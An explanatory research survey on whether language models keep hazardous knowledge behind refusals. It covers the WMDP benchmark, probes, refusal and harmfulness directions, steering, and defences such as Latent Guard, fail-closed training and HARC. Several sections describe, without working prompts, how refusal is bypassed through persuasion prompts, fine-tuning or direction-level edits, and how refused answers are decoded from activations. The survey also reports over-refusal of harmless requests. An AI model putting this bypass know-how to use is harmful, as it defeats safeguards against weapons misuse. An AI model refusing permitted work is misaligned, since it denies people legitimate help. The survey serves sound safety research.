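# Dangerous knowledge inside AI models and their willingness to reveal it

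## What does it mean for a model to know something dangerous and decline to say it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Some of that writing covers pathogens, toxic chemicals and the weak points of computer networks, so a model can acquire hazardous knowledge. This is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse requests for such information. A model refuses when it declines to answer a request because it treats the request as harmful.

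Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work as well as harm. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) gives the example of virology, where the facts behind vaccine development also make a biological threat easier to create. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask nearly the same question. A model that refuses both is refusing the researcher's harmless request, which is called over-refusal, but answering both helps the attacker.

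Researchers in this field mostly say that a model "knows" a fact if, under suitable conditions, it produces the right answer or picks it out from wrong ones. This definition leaves open whether the model has beliefs or understands anything.

### How a model stores knowledge and learns to refuse

Harding and Sharadin explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a language model is, at its core, a mathematical function. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token and adds it to the end of the list. The function then runs again on the longer list. Its parameters, also called weights, determine what it computes. They are billions of numbers arranged in layers that process the text one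 after another.

Pretraining sets those numbers. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's scores with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters so that the right token would have scored a little higher. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters facts one by one, but a model cannot reliably complete "The capital of Australia is" unless its parameters favour "Canberra". Training on a virology paper shapes the parameters in the same way. The resulting knowledge has no obvious location in the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of parameters whose deletion would remove factual knowledge and spare the model's other abilities, and did not find one.

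Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, explains that such a model is better thought of as trying to continue its prompt than as trying to help, so it tends to follow buggy code with more buggy code. Given a hazardous question, a base model might continue with an answer, or with four more questions in the style of an exam paper.

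Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning*, a textbook chapter, divides the work into instruction tuning and preference alignment. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, here requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they train it towards the kind of response that people prefer when they compare several. Developers can teach refusal at both stages, by pairing harmful requests with polite refusals in the example data and by favouring refusals over helpful answers in the comparisons. After enough of this training, the model gives the opening words of a refusal the highest score when it receives a hazardous question. Nothing in the procedure directly rewards the model for losing the answer, and only experiments can show whether it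 does so anyway.

### Knowing and being willing

Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts or trains it effectively, and willingness is what it tends to do when someone asks in the ordinary way. The two vary independently, which gives four cases. In the table, the example of a willing model is a general assistant, and the example of an unwilling one is a homework tutor whose developers trained it never to give final answers.

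| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The assistant gets the question "What is 17 × 24?" and answers 408. | The tutor gets the same question and replies with its standard sentence, "I can't give final answers." |
| Does not know | The assistant gets a question about the name of the user's first dog and guesses "Max". | The tutor gets an exercise that is far too hard for it and replies with the same standard sentence. |

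The willing column sorts itself out, because an ignorant model that answers will make mistakes and someone can count them. The unwilling column does not. Suppose the tutor refuses every request for a final answer, whether or not it could have worked the answer out. The probability of seeing a refusal is then the same in both cells, the ratio between the two probabilities is 1, and by Bayes' rule an observer who sees a refusal should leave the odds of "knows" against "does not know" exactly where they were. A thousand refusals add no more than one. (A tutor that gave hints would be different, since a good hint gives away some knowledge.)

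For hazardous knowledge, it matters a great deal which of these two cells a model is in. Someone who gets past the refusal of a model that knows the answer obtains it, while the same person would get only a guess from a model that doesn't know. The difference matters even more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer can no longer intervene.

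### WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge

To find out what a model knows, researchers need questions with settled answers. Most researchers in this field use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) questions, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists in biology, computer security and chemistry first wrote threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. An early version of the paper counted 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

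Publishing dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of what they were worried about. Published research on making known pathogens more transmissible, for instance, is a precursor to developing new ones. They set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. The two models they tested scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones.

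Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. Random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so the raw score overstates what it knows. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 81.6% in biology and 51.8% in cybersecurity. With this crude correction for guessing, it knew about 75% of the biology answers and 36% of the cybersecurity answers.

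A high score is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Li and colleagues point out that a model may hold the separate facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They also suspect memorisation, since many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training text. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than producing one. When Lee and colleagues gave the biology questions to Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, it scored 79.2% with the options and 42.7% without them. The correction above for guessing lowers 79.2% to about 72%, so guessing explains only part of the drop. Some of the rest may come from questions that make little sense without the options.

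Low scores are even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That is reasonable when the scoring forces the model to choose among four letters, but not when the model can refuse and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous questions, its score on the biology set fell from 79.2% to 1.9%. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would have scored 25%, so the 1.9% measures the fine-tuned model's willingness to answer and doesn't show how much it still knows.

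### Looking inside

If answers cannot separate the two unwilling cells, examining the model's internal workings might. While a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. In Qwen2.5-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Texts that the model treats alike tend to lie near one another in this space.

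A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict a piece of information from activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the list h by a weight, add up the results and a constant b, and compare the totals, w·h + b, for the possible labels. Li and colleagues used linear probes on models from which they had tried to remove hazardous knowledge, because such a model might still have the knowledge but not output it. They trained a probe on half of the WMDP questions, with the correct letter as the label, and tested it on the other half. If a probe clearly beats the 25% expected from guessing, the activations carry information about the right answer, whatever the model writes. This does not show that the model uses that information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

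A direction is a line in the space of activations along which one concept varies. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtract:

d = mean(h for hazardous questions) − mean(h for harmless questions)

Lee and colleagues compared the activations produced by WMDP's biology questions and ordinary virology exam questions in two versions of Qwen2.5-14B that they had trained to refuse. The questions differed most along an axis almost parallel to the line from the average virology question to the average hazardous one (a cosine of 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 means exactly parallel). The activations therefore ordered the questions roughly from benign to hazardous, but with considerable overlap. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions, as one would expect of dual-use knowledge.

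Finding a direction only establishes a correlation. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of d to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd, and check whether the output changes.

### What "capable" means

Probes and steering provide evidence about capability, but the term still needs a definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proposed an influential one, under which a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. The paper lists sufficient conditions for this. One is that prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or directly editing the model can get it to do the task. Another is that the model can do a second task that requires the first. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, by any of these methods, is called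 elicitation.

The authors applied the idea to bugs. They gave Codex programming problems preceded by three worked examples, with either correct solutions or subtly faulty ones. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, the authors concluded that it was capable of better code than it produced after faulty ones. They thought it unlikely that the model did worse only because the input was unfamiliar, since ordinary code is full of such bugs.

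Applied to refusal, the definition puts a model in the "knows" row if a little fine-tuning makes it answer. The authors acknowledged in a footnote that the definition had problems. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed attempt at elicitation does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since the attempt may have been poor. The technique must also draw on what is latent in the model "rather than adding new capabilities", but fine-tuning can do either, and requiring it to be "much smaller" than pretraining does not set a threshold. If a few hundred training examples contain the hazardous facts themselves, a model that recites them afterwards may have learned them from those examples.

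The philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. In their version for models, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They use "trying" only as a label for that explanation, and they offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, then replacing 23 with 24 will change its answer, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" will not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gives the right answer, but it fails the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

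Blanket refusal fails at the same point, because the reply stays the same when one hazardous question is swapped for another. On this account, the model was not trying to answer, so an evaluator excludes its refusals rather than counting them as failures. That seems right, but it leaves the evaluator with nothing to count when a model refuses everything. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts, and suggest that in such cases evaluators may have to look at the model's internal states.

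The two definitions differ on fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, and treat prompts, filters and the procedure for picking tokens as background conditions that an evaluator may vary. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so strictly speaking it produces a different model, and they would credit any resulting successes to that new model. The Codex definition credits them to the original. Harding and Sharadin's narrower definition may be the relevant one for a model behind a company's interface, where users control little beyond the prompt, but the broader Codex definition is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it.

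In one respect, hazardous knowledge calls for a lower bar than either definition suggests. Harding and Sharadin want to exclude success by memorisation, because someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries has not shown that he can detect forgeries. But a dangerous protocol that a model repeats word for word from its training text is as useful to an attacker as one that it worked out. Harding and Sharadin also allow that for some harmful outputs a single success may be cause for concern, so the reliability required depends on the ability in question.

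### Knowing that and knowing how

Facts may also be the wrong thing to count. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and denied that knowing how reduces to knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments. One is that no stock of truths would by itself turn a stupid player into a clever one. Another is that if acting intelligently always required consulting a proposition first, then consulting it intelligently would require consulting a further proposition, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act.

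Stanley and Williamson (2001) reply in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a species of knowing that. To know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They resist the regress by arguing that only intentional actions draw on know-how, and that a person can use a fact without intending to consult it. The standard objection describes a novice whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The novice now knows the fact but still does not know how to swim. Defenders answer that the novice does not grasp the fact in a practical way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find this notion of practical grasp obscure or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

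WMDP's four-option questions mostly test knowledge of facts, although Li and colleagues say that some test tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. If Ryle is right, no score on such a test could establish that a model knows how to make a weapon. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a test of facts might do so in principle, but it would have to cover the right facts, and the model would have to grasp them in the right way. In practice, a high score is a reason to investigate further on either view.

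One case in the philosophical debate is a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt that she cannot perform herself, and whose pupils may still learn it from her. A model that only writes text is closer to this instructor than to the swimmer. Harding and Sharadin note that what a user can do with a model's help is a different question from what the model can do. With hazardous knowledge, the user does the damage.

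With these terms defined, two questions remain. The first is whether hazardous knowledge survives in a model that has learned to refuse. The second is whether a model's own understanding of what is harmful can be used to make it refuse the right requests. These questions need separate answers because Orgad and colleagues found that a model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise a harmful request and explain what is wrong with it.

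## What happens inside a model when it refuses?

The software that runs a chat model places each request in a template, which adds a few marker tokens to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model processes the request and the markers before it produces the first word of a reply, and its activations at each token can depend on all earlier tokens. At the last marker it scores possible opening words, so whatever makes "I'm sorry" more likely than "Sure" must be present in the activations by then. Researchers have tried to work out which tokens and layers carry information about harm, which carry the refusal, and how information about harm leads to refusal.

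### The refusal direction

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, running 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each. For every combination of layer and marker token after the request, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then tested the candidates on further requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least, which they called the refusal direction.

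Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked. With the direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". In all 13 models, refusing harmful requests depended on this one direction.

It is less clear what the direction represents. A well-trained chat model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so the subtraction doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal. In the yoga example, the added direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made a refusal likely, and the model then produced the sort of reason that usually follows one.

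### Judging harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where chat models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They examined activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker of the template. The model has the whole request available at both positions, but Zhao and colleagues had noticed that refusal depends partly on the markers, which suggested that something relevant happens between the two.

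At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had refused and another of harmless requests that it had answered. Then they checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model had handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the request, these requests lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last marker, these requests lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. The activations therefore separate requests by harmfulness first and, a few tokens later, by whether the model will refuse.

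The paper measures how close a request's activations are to a cluster and calls this closeness the model's "belief" about the request. For some prompts written to get past refusal, the activations at the end of the request still placed it firmly among the harmful ones, but those at the last marker had shifted towards an answer.

Subtracting the averages at the end of the request, rather than at the markers, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.1 between them. But adding it to the activations also makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions represent different things. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used "reply inversion". They turned each request into a question about harm, such as whether a user's wish to make a cake could cause harm, and told the model to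 answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply, therefore means that the request is harmful, and "No", which sounds like a refusal, means that it is harmless.

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
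| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", as one would expect if it altered how the model classified the request. If it only made words of refusal more likely, the answer would have stayed at "No". The refusal direction produced "No" in both rows, even for the bomb, where "No" meant that it was harmless.

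One reader objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. On that view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in this test, which casts doubt on the claim that it controls refusal. The authors replied that the name is mainly a functional label for a direction that makes words with a refusing sense more likely, and that context determines whether the result is a true refusal. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, a steered model would sometimes decline outright and sometimes answer with something like "No". This reply leaves open whether models represent declining as a concept or have only learned a set of phrases. The objection doesn't affect the evidence for the harmfulness direction, which rests on the change from "No" to "Certainly", whether or not the "No" counts as a refusal.

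Another worry is that researchers measure harmfulness at the last token of a request, where activations also reflect which token it is. If most of the harmless examples ended in a full stop and most of the harmful ones did not, the direction found by subtraction would partly represent full stops. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the final token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. After a correction, readings from pairs of models trained in the same way still correlated at 0.74, about as well as readings of refusal did, so something reproducible remains. Punctuation is also unlikely to explain the reply inversion results. But a cluster diagram is weak evidence unless the harmful and harmless requests end alike.

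Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a filter called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster its activations are closer to at its last token. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. On harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past the chat model Qwen2's refusal, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 17.8%. Qwen2 had answered these prompts even though its activations contained usable information about harm. Zhao and colleagues single out this result, and across all the attacks they claim only that Latent Guard is comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better.

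The harmfulness signal also barely changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that models still recognize harm after the weights used to generate harmful content are pruned.

### From the middle layers to the last

The process can be ordered by depth in the network as well as by position in the text. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced harm and refusal through the layers of Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models often refuse a request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training text. Kompella and Mahajan tested whether this happens because the model fails to detect harm in the second language. They used 100 malicious prompts, each paired with a benign counterpart, in English,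 Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

The model's middle layers represented harm in largely the same way in English and the Indian languages, although the signal was stronger in English. At layer 11 (the last is layer 18), the harmfulness directions for English and for the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.9. A probe trained to identify the prompt's language was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% at layer 11, where guessing would give 17%.

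Refusal appeared in later layers than harmfulness and along a different direction. The difference in activations between replies that refused and replies that complied was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer (a cosine of at most 0.10). This difference was small in the early layers and largest in the last. Sarvam-30B sends each token through 6 of 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and differences in which experts are associated with harm may explain why refusal is uneven across languages. Of the ten experts most associated with harm in English at layer 11, between five and seven were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By layer 18, at most two were.

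Kompella and Mahajan used steering to test whether the harmfulness direction leads to refusal, even though the two directions are separate. When they added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network, refusing words became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they added it at every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and 4% of benign prompts. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Steering worked well in layers 5 to 10 and lost most of its effect after layers 11 and 12, which is probably where the model commits to refusing or answering. The harm signal does lead to refusal, but in Sarvam-30B the refusal builds up as the model writes. The finding about gradual build-up rests on that model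 alone, because their second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does not write out its reasoning.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, report a somewhat different geometry in Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. Both papers report a separation late in the network, but their results differ for the middle layers. Different definitions of the refusal direction may explain some of this difference. Chua and colleagues computed it as Arditi and colleagues had, from harmful and harmless prompts, so it partly reflects harmfulness. Kompella and Mahajan contrasted refusing replies with complying ones.

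Chua and colleagues also studied activations during the harmful replies produced by three attacks. While the model was processing the prompt, one attack weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, another weakened the harmfulness signal, and a third weakened both. But when the researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the replies, the harmfulness signal was strong for two of the attacks and moderate for the third. The signal can therefore be weak while a model processes a harmful request and return once it is answering, too late to prevent the harmful reply.

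### How much moral knowledge goes into a refusal

Recognizing harmful requests is a small part of what a language model has learned about right and wrong. The model can also tell honesty from deceit in a story, or draw the moral of a fable. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how much of this wider understanding affects the decision to refuse. It mainly studies OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes versions from many points in pretraining and post-training, so outsiders can see when each part forms.

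Reblitz-Richardson first found directions for moral content in the same way, using pairs of morally loaded and neutral texts. In a typical pair, the moral text describes a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and the neutral text describes a woman counting her change before she leaves the shop. Three datasets each gave one direction, and together these directions span a "moral subspace". The cosine between this subspace and the fully pretrained model's was 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later training did not rotate it further.

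Post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism, but some trace of it exists earlier, and base models do occasionally refuse. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same harmful-minus-harmless contrast to the base model and found a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155 (an angle of about 81 degrees), roughly twice the 0.070 that marks the upper end of the range expected for unrelated directions in activations with the same pattern of variation.

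The paper's contrast between 0.999 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal is a little unfair, because the first figure compares two stages of pretraining and the second compares the model before and after post-training. The precursor of refusal also became stable during pretraining, as its cosine to its own final state rose from 0.93 to 1.0. A fair comparison looks at both before and after post-training, which gives 0.757 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal. That gap is still large and supports the conclusion that refusal is mostly new.

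Reblitz-Richardson tested what the refusal decision depends on using pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as asking for help to embezzle an employer's money or to manage it honestly. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson replaced some of its activations with those from its run on the other. If copying certain information across moves the model towards refusing, the decision depends on that information. The experiment copied only moral content, in slices of increasing size, and recorded two internal readings, one for refusal and one for the model's moral judgement. The table shows the share of the full effect that each slice reproduced.

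| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral content kept changing the model's judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect. Copying the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the rest of the model's moral understanding.

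This causal test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, running from −0.07 to 0.39. The main evidence is that the refusal column is flat in both batches of pairs. OLMo-3 is also an odd model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in the set graded by intent.

The results were different in Llama-3.1-8B, where moral content moved refusal (0.85) about as much as it moved judgement (0.79), and the harmfulness direction alone reproduced only 0.59. Disrupting refusal in Llama also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, whereas accuracy hardly changed in OLMo-3. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and were inconclusive. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, the refusal direction aligned with harm, but that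 evidence is only correlational. Its decision could also still change during the reasoning. Inserting an argument that a harmless request was harmful made it refuse in all seven cases, and inserting an argument that a harmful request was harmless often made it comply. The paper's title describes OLMo-3 well and probably GPT-OSS, but not Llama.

### Declining for reasons other than harm

Models also have reasons to decline that are unrelated to danger. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and a model asked for it should say so, but many give a number. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, paired with similar questions that do. A single direction in the model's activations distinguished the two kinds before the model wrote anything. Given one impossible and one answerable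 question chosen at random, it identified the impossible one about 94% of the time.

That direction was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction for harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087 after Du and Hu removed the variation that answerable questions share. Without that step the average is 0.24, which they attribute mostly to shared topics and formats. Steering along the impossibility direction changed how often models acknowledged the problem. In the clearest cases, the change was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with random directions. The models had the information and it could affect their behaviour, but training had not connected it to a refusal. Du and Hu call this a failure of routing rather than of recognition, and the same description fits the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered in the Latent Guard tests.

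*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It compared refusals for safety with refusals from ignorance, using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In a typical set, one question asks for private information about a real person, another asks for the same information about a person who does not exist, and each has a harmless, answerable counterpart. The shift from answering to refusing had much the same direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

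The difference probably comes from how each team chose its questions. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six of their models refused both of the questions they were supposed to refuse. Du and Hu studied questions that models tend to answer when they shouldn't, and almost none of the replies they found used standard refusal language. When a model declines for lack of knowledge, it apparently uses much of the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests, but detecting that a question has no answer is not enough to activate that mechanism.

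The overlap found by Son and colleagues was uneven. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from ordinary answers also classified 80–86% of the ignorance cases correctly. A probe trained on ignorance was right on only 58–63% of the safety cases, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", and what remained separated words about legality and privacy from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues call the process "commit-then-specify" because the model settles on refusing before it works out the stated grounds. If they are right, the reason a model gives for refusing may be poor evidence of what caused the refusal, as the yoga example suggested.

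### Why refusal is so thin

Models refuse requests about weapons, fraud, malware and much else, yet surprisingly, much of this refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the wording of the training examples. Developers teach refusal with thousands of replies that begin in nearly the same way, often with "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

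The argument starts from how a model scores its next token. For each token k in its vocabulary, the model has a list of numbers w_k, and the token's score is w_k·h plus a constant, where h is the activation in the last layer. Suppose that a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal that begins with token r. The change in h that would most quickly make r more likely is

Δh ∝ w_r − Σ p_k w_k

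where p_k is the probability the model currently gives to token k. The second term varies from request to request. The first is the same for every refusal that starts with r. If all the refusals start alike, a request about poison and a request about fraud push the activations in nearly the same direction.

Labunets measures the spread with the "stable rank", which is roughly the number of directions that matter. For the first words of the refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. If every refusal starts with "I", the stable rank is 1, and with 16 equally common openings it is 16. The activations need not follow the wording closely, because the parameters that turn activations into words are shared and training changes them all at once. But in OLMo-2-1B, the small model studied, the activations associated with refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across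 60 harmful prompts.

Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the versions once each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made it depend less on any single direction. Labunets also found no working refusal direction in the base model but a clear one after supervised fine-tuning, as Reblitz-Richardson did in a larger OLMo model. Labunets tested only one model, with about a billion parameters, and thinks varied wording alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

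### Building refusal with spare parts

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it denies access when a part breaks, like a lock that stays shut in a power cut. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because the model complies when one internal signal is weak. They propose training in rounds. In each round they find the direction that refusal currently depends on, block it along with those found earlier, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. To keep the model from refusing everything, they also train it to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts, including some that only look dangerous.

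The researchers ran ten rounds of training on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and then tried six kinds of attack. Averaged over models and attacks, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Four other training methods left it at between 2.1% and 11.1%, but the difference from the best of them was not statistically significant. In Llama 3 8B, the refusals barely depended on any of the directions found in training. With all ten blocked, the model still gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests. In a version trained by blocking one direction at a time, the figure was 97%. The last five directions hardly varied with the prompt, and the researchers suspect that by then a single direction could no longer describe how the model refused.

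The retraining also increased over-refusal. Coalson and Hong report that the retrained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, but this average gives equal weight to ordinary prompts, which are easy, and to a set of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harder set is the most relevant to a researcher with a dual-use question, and average compliance on it fell from 92% to 80%. The change varied widely between models, with Qwen2.5-14B rising from 94% to 96% and Llama 2 7B falling from 72% to 46%.

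Chua and colleagues tried to repair the routing instead. Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests and stay low on harmless ones. The training covers both the prompt and the first part of the reply, so a model that misses the harm in a request has another chance to recognize it when it starts to answer. HARC reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by a factor of between four and five, and the models refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the originals did. Chua and colleagues claim this protection only against attackers who can only write prompts. HARC is not meant to withstand someone who retrains or edits the model, which anyone can do if its weights are open, and its training objective does nothing to remove hazardous knowledge.

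## Is the dangerous knowledge still there behind the refusal?

A model that refuses to give dangerous information may still have that information in its parameters, or training may have damaged it. Asking the model doesn't show which is true, because it refuses in both cases. Some researchers have instead tried to read the information from the model's activations while it processes a harmless sentence. Others have deleted parameters until a model could barely write harmful answers, then checked what else it had lost.

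### Reading refused answers from a harmless sentence

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B) for numbers that such models often decline to give. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The questions included the average IQ in a country, the percentage of people in an occupation who have a criminal record, and the share of a politician's statements that are lies. On average, the models refused 63% of the time.

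The researchers then used two prompts that get past refusal and recorded the number each model gave. In a separate run, they gave the model only the sentence "This document describes [entity]", with the name of the country, job or person filled in, and saved the activations at the last token. That sentence contains no request, so the model has nothing to refuse. They trained a linear probe to predict the recorded number from these activations. Each activation has thousands of values and there are only 222 countries, so an unrestricted probe could fit any set of answers perfectly. They therefore penalised large weights and tested the probe on entities left out of training.

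The correlation between the probe's predictions and the models' answers exceeded 0.8 for the average IQ of a country. For occupations, it was around 0.7 on most questions in Gemma 2 9B and above 0.9 on some, while the two smaller models often reached about 0.6. The share of the variance that the predictions account for is the square of the correlation, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.8, 49% for 0.7 and 36% for 0.6. These figures are somewhat inflated because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each question.

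They also tested whether the information dates from pretraining. Base models rarely refuse, so the researchers asked them the same questions. They trained probes to predict the base models' answers from their activations, then applied these probes unchanged to the chat models. On many questions, especially about countries, the transferred probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models. Because their weights were fixed, the transferred probes would have failed if post-training had erased the information or moved it to a very different direction. They did poorly on questions about political leaders and invented people, where the probes trained on the chat models had mostly done poorly too.

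A last experiment asked whether the models use this information in other tasks. For each question, the researchers sampled 15,000 pairs of entities and had the model choose between them, for example by naming the country with more income inequality. They turned the choices into a score s for each entity with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

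P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

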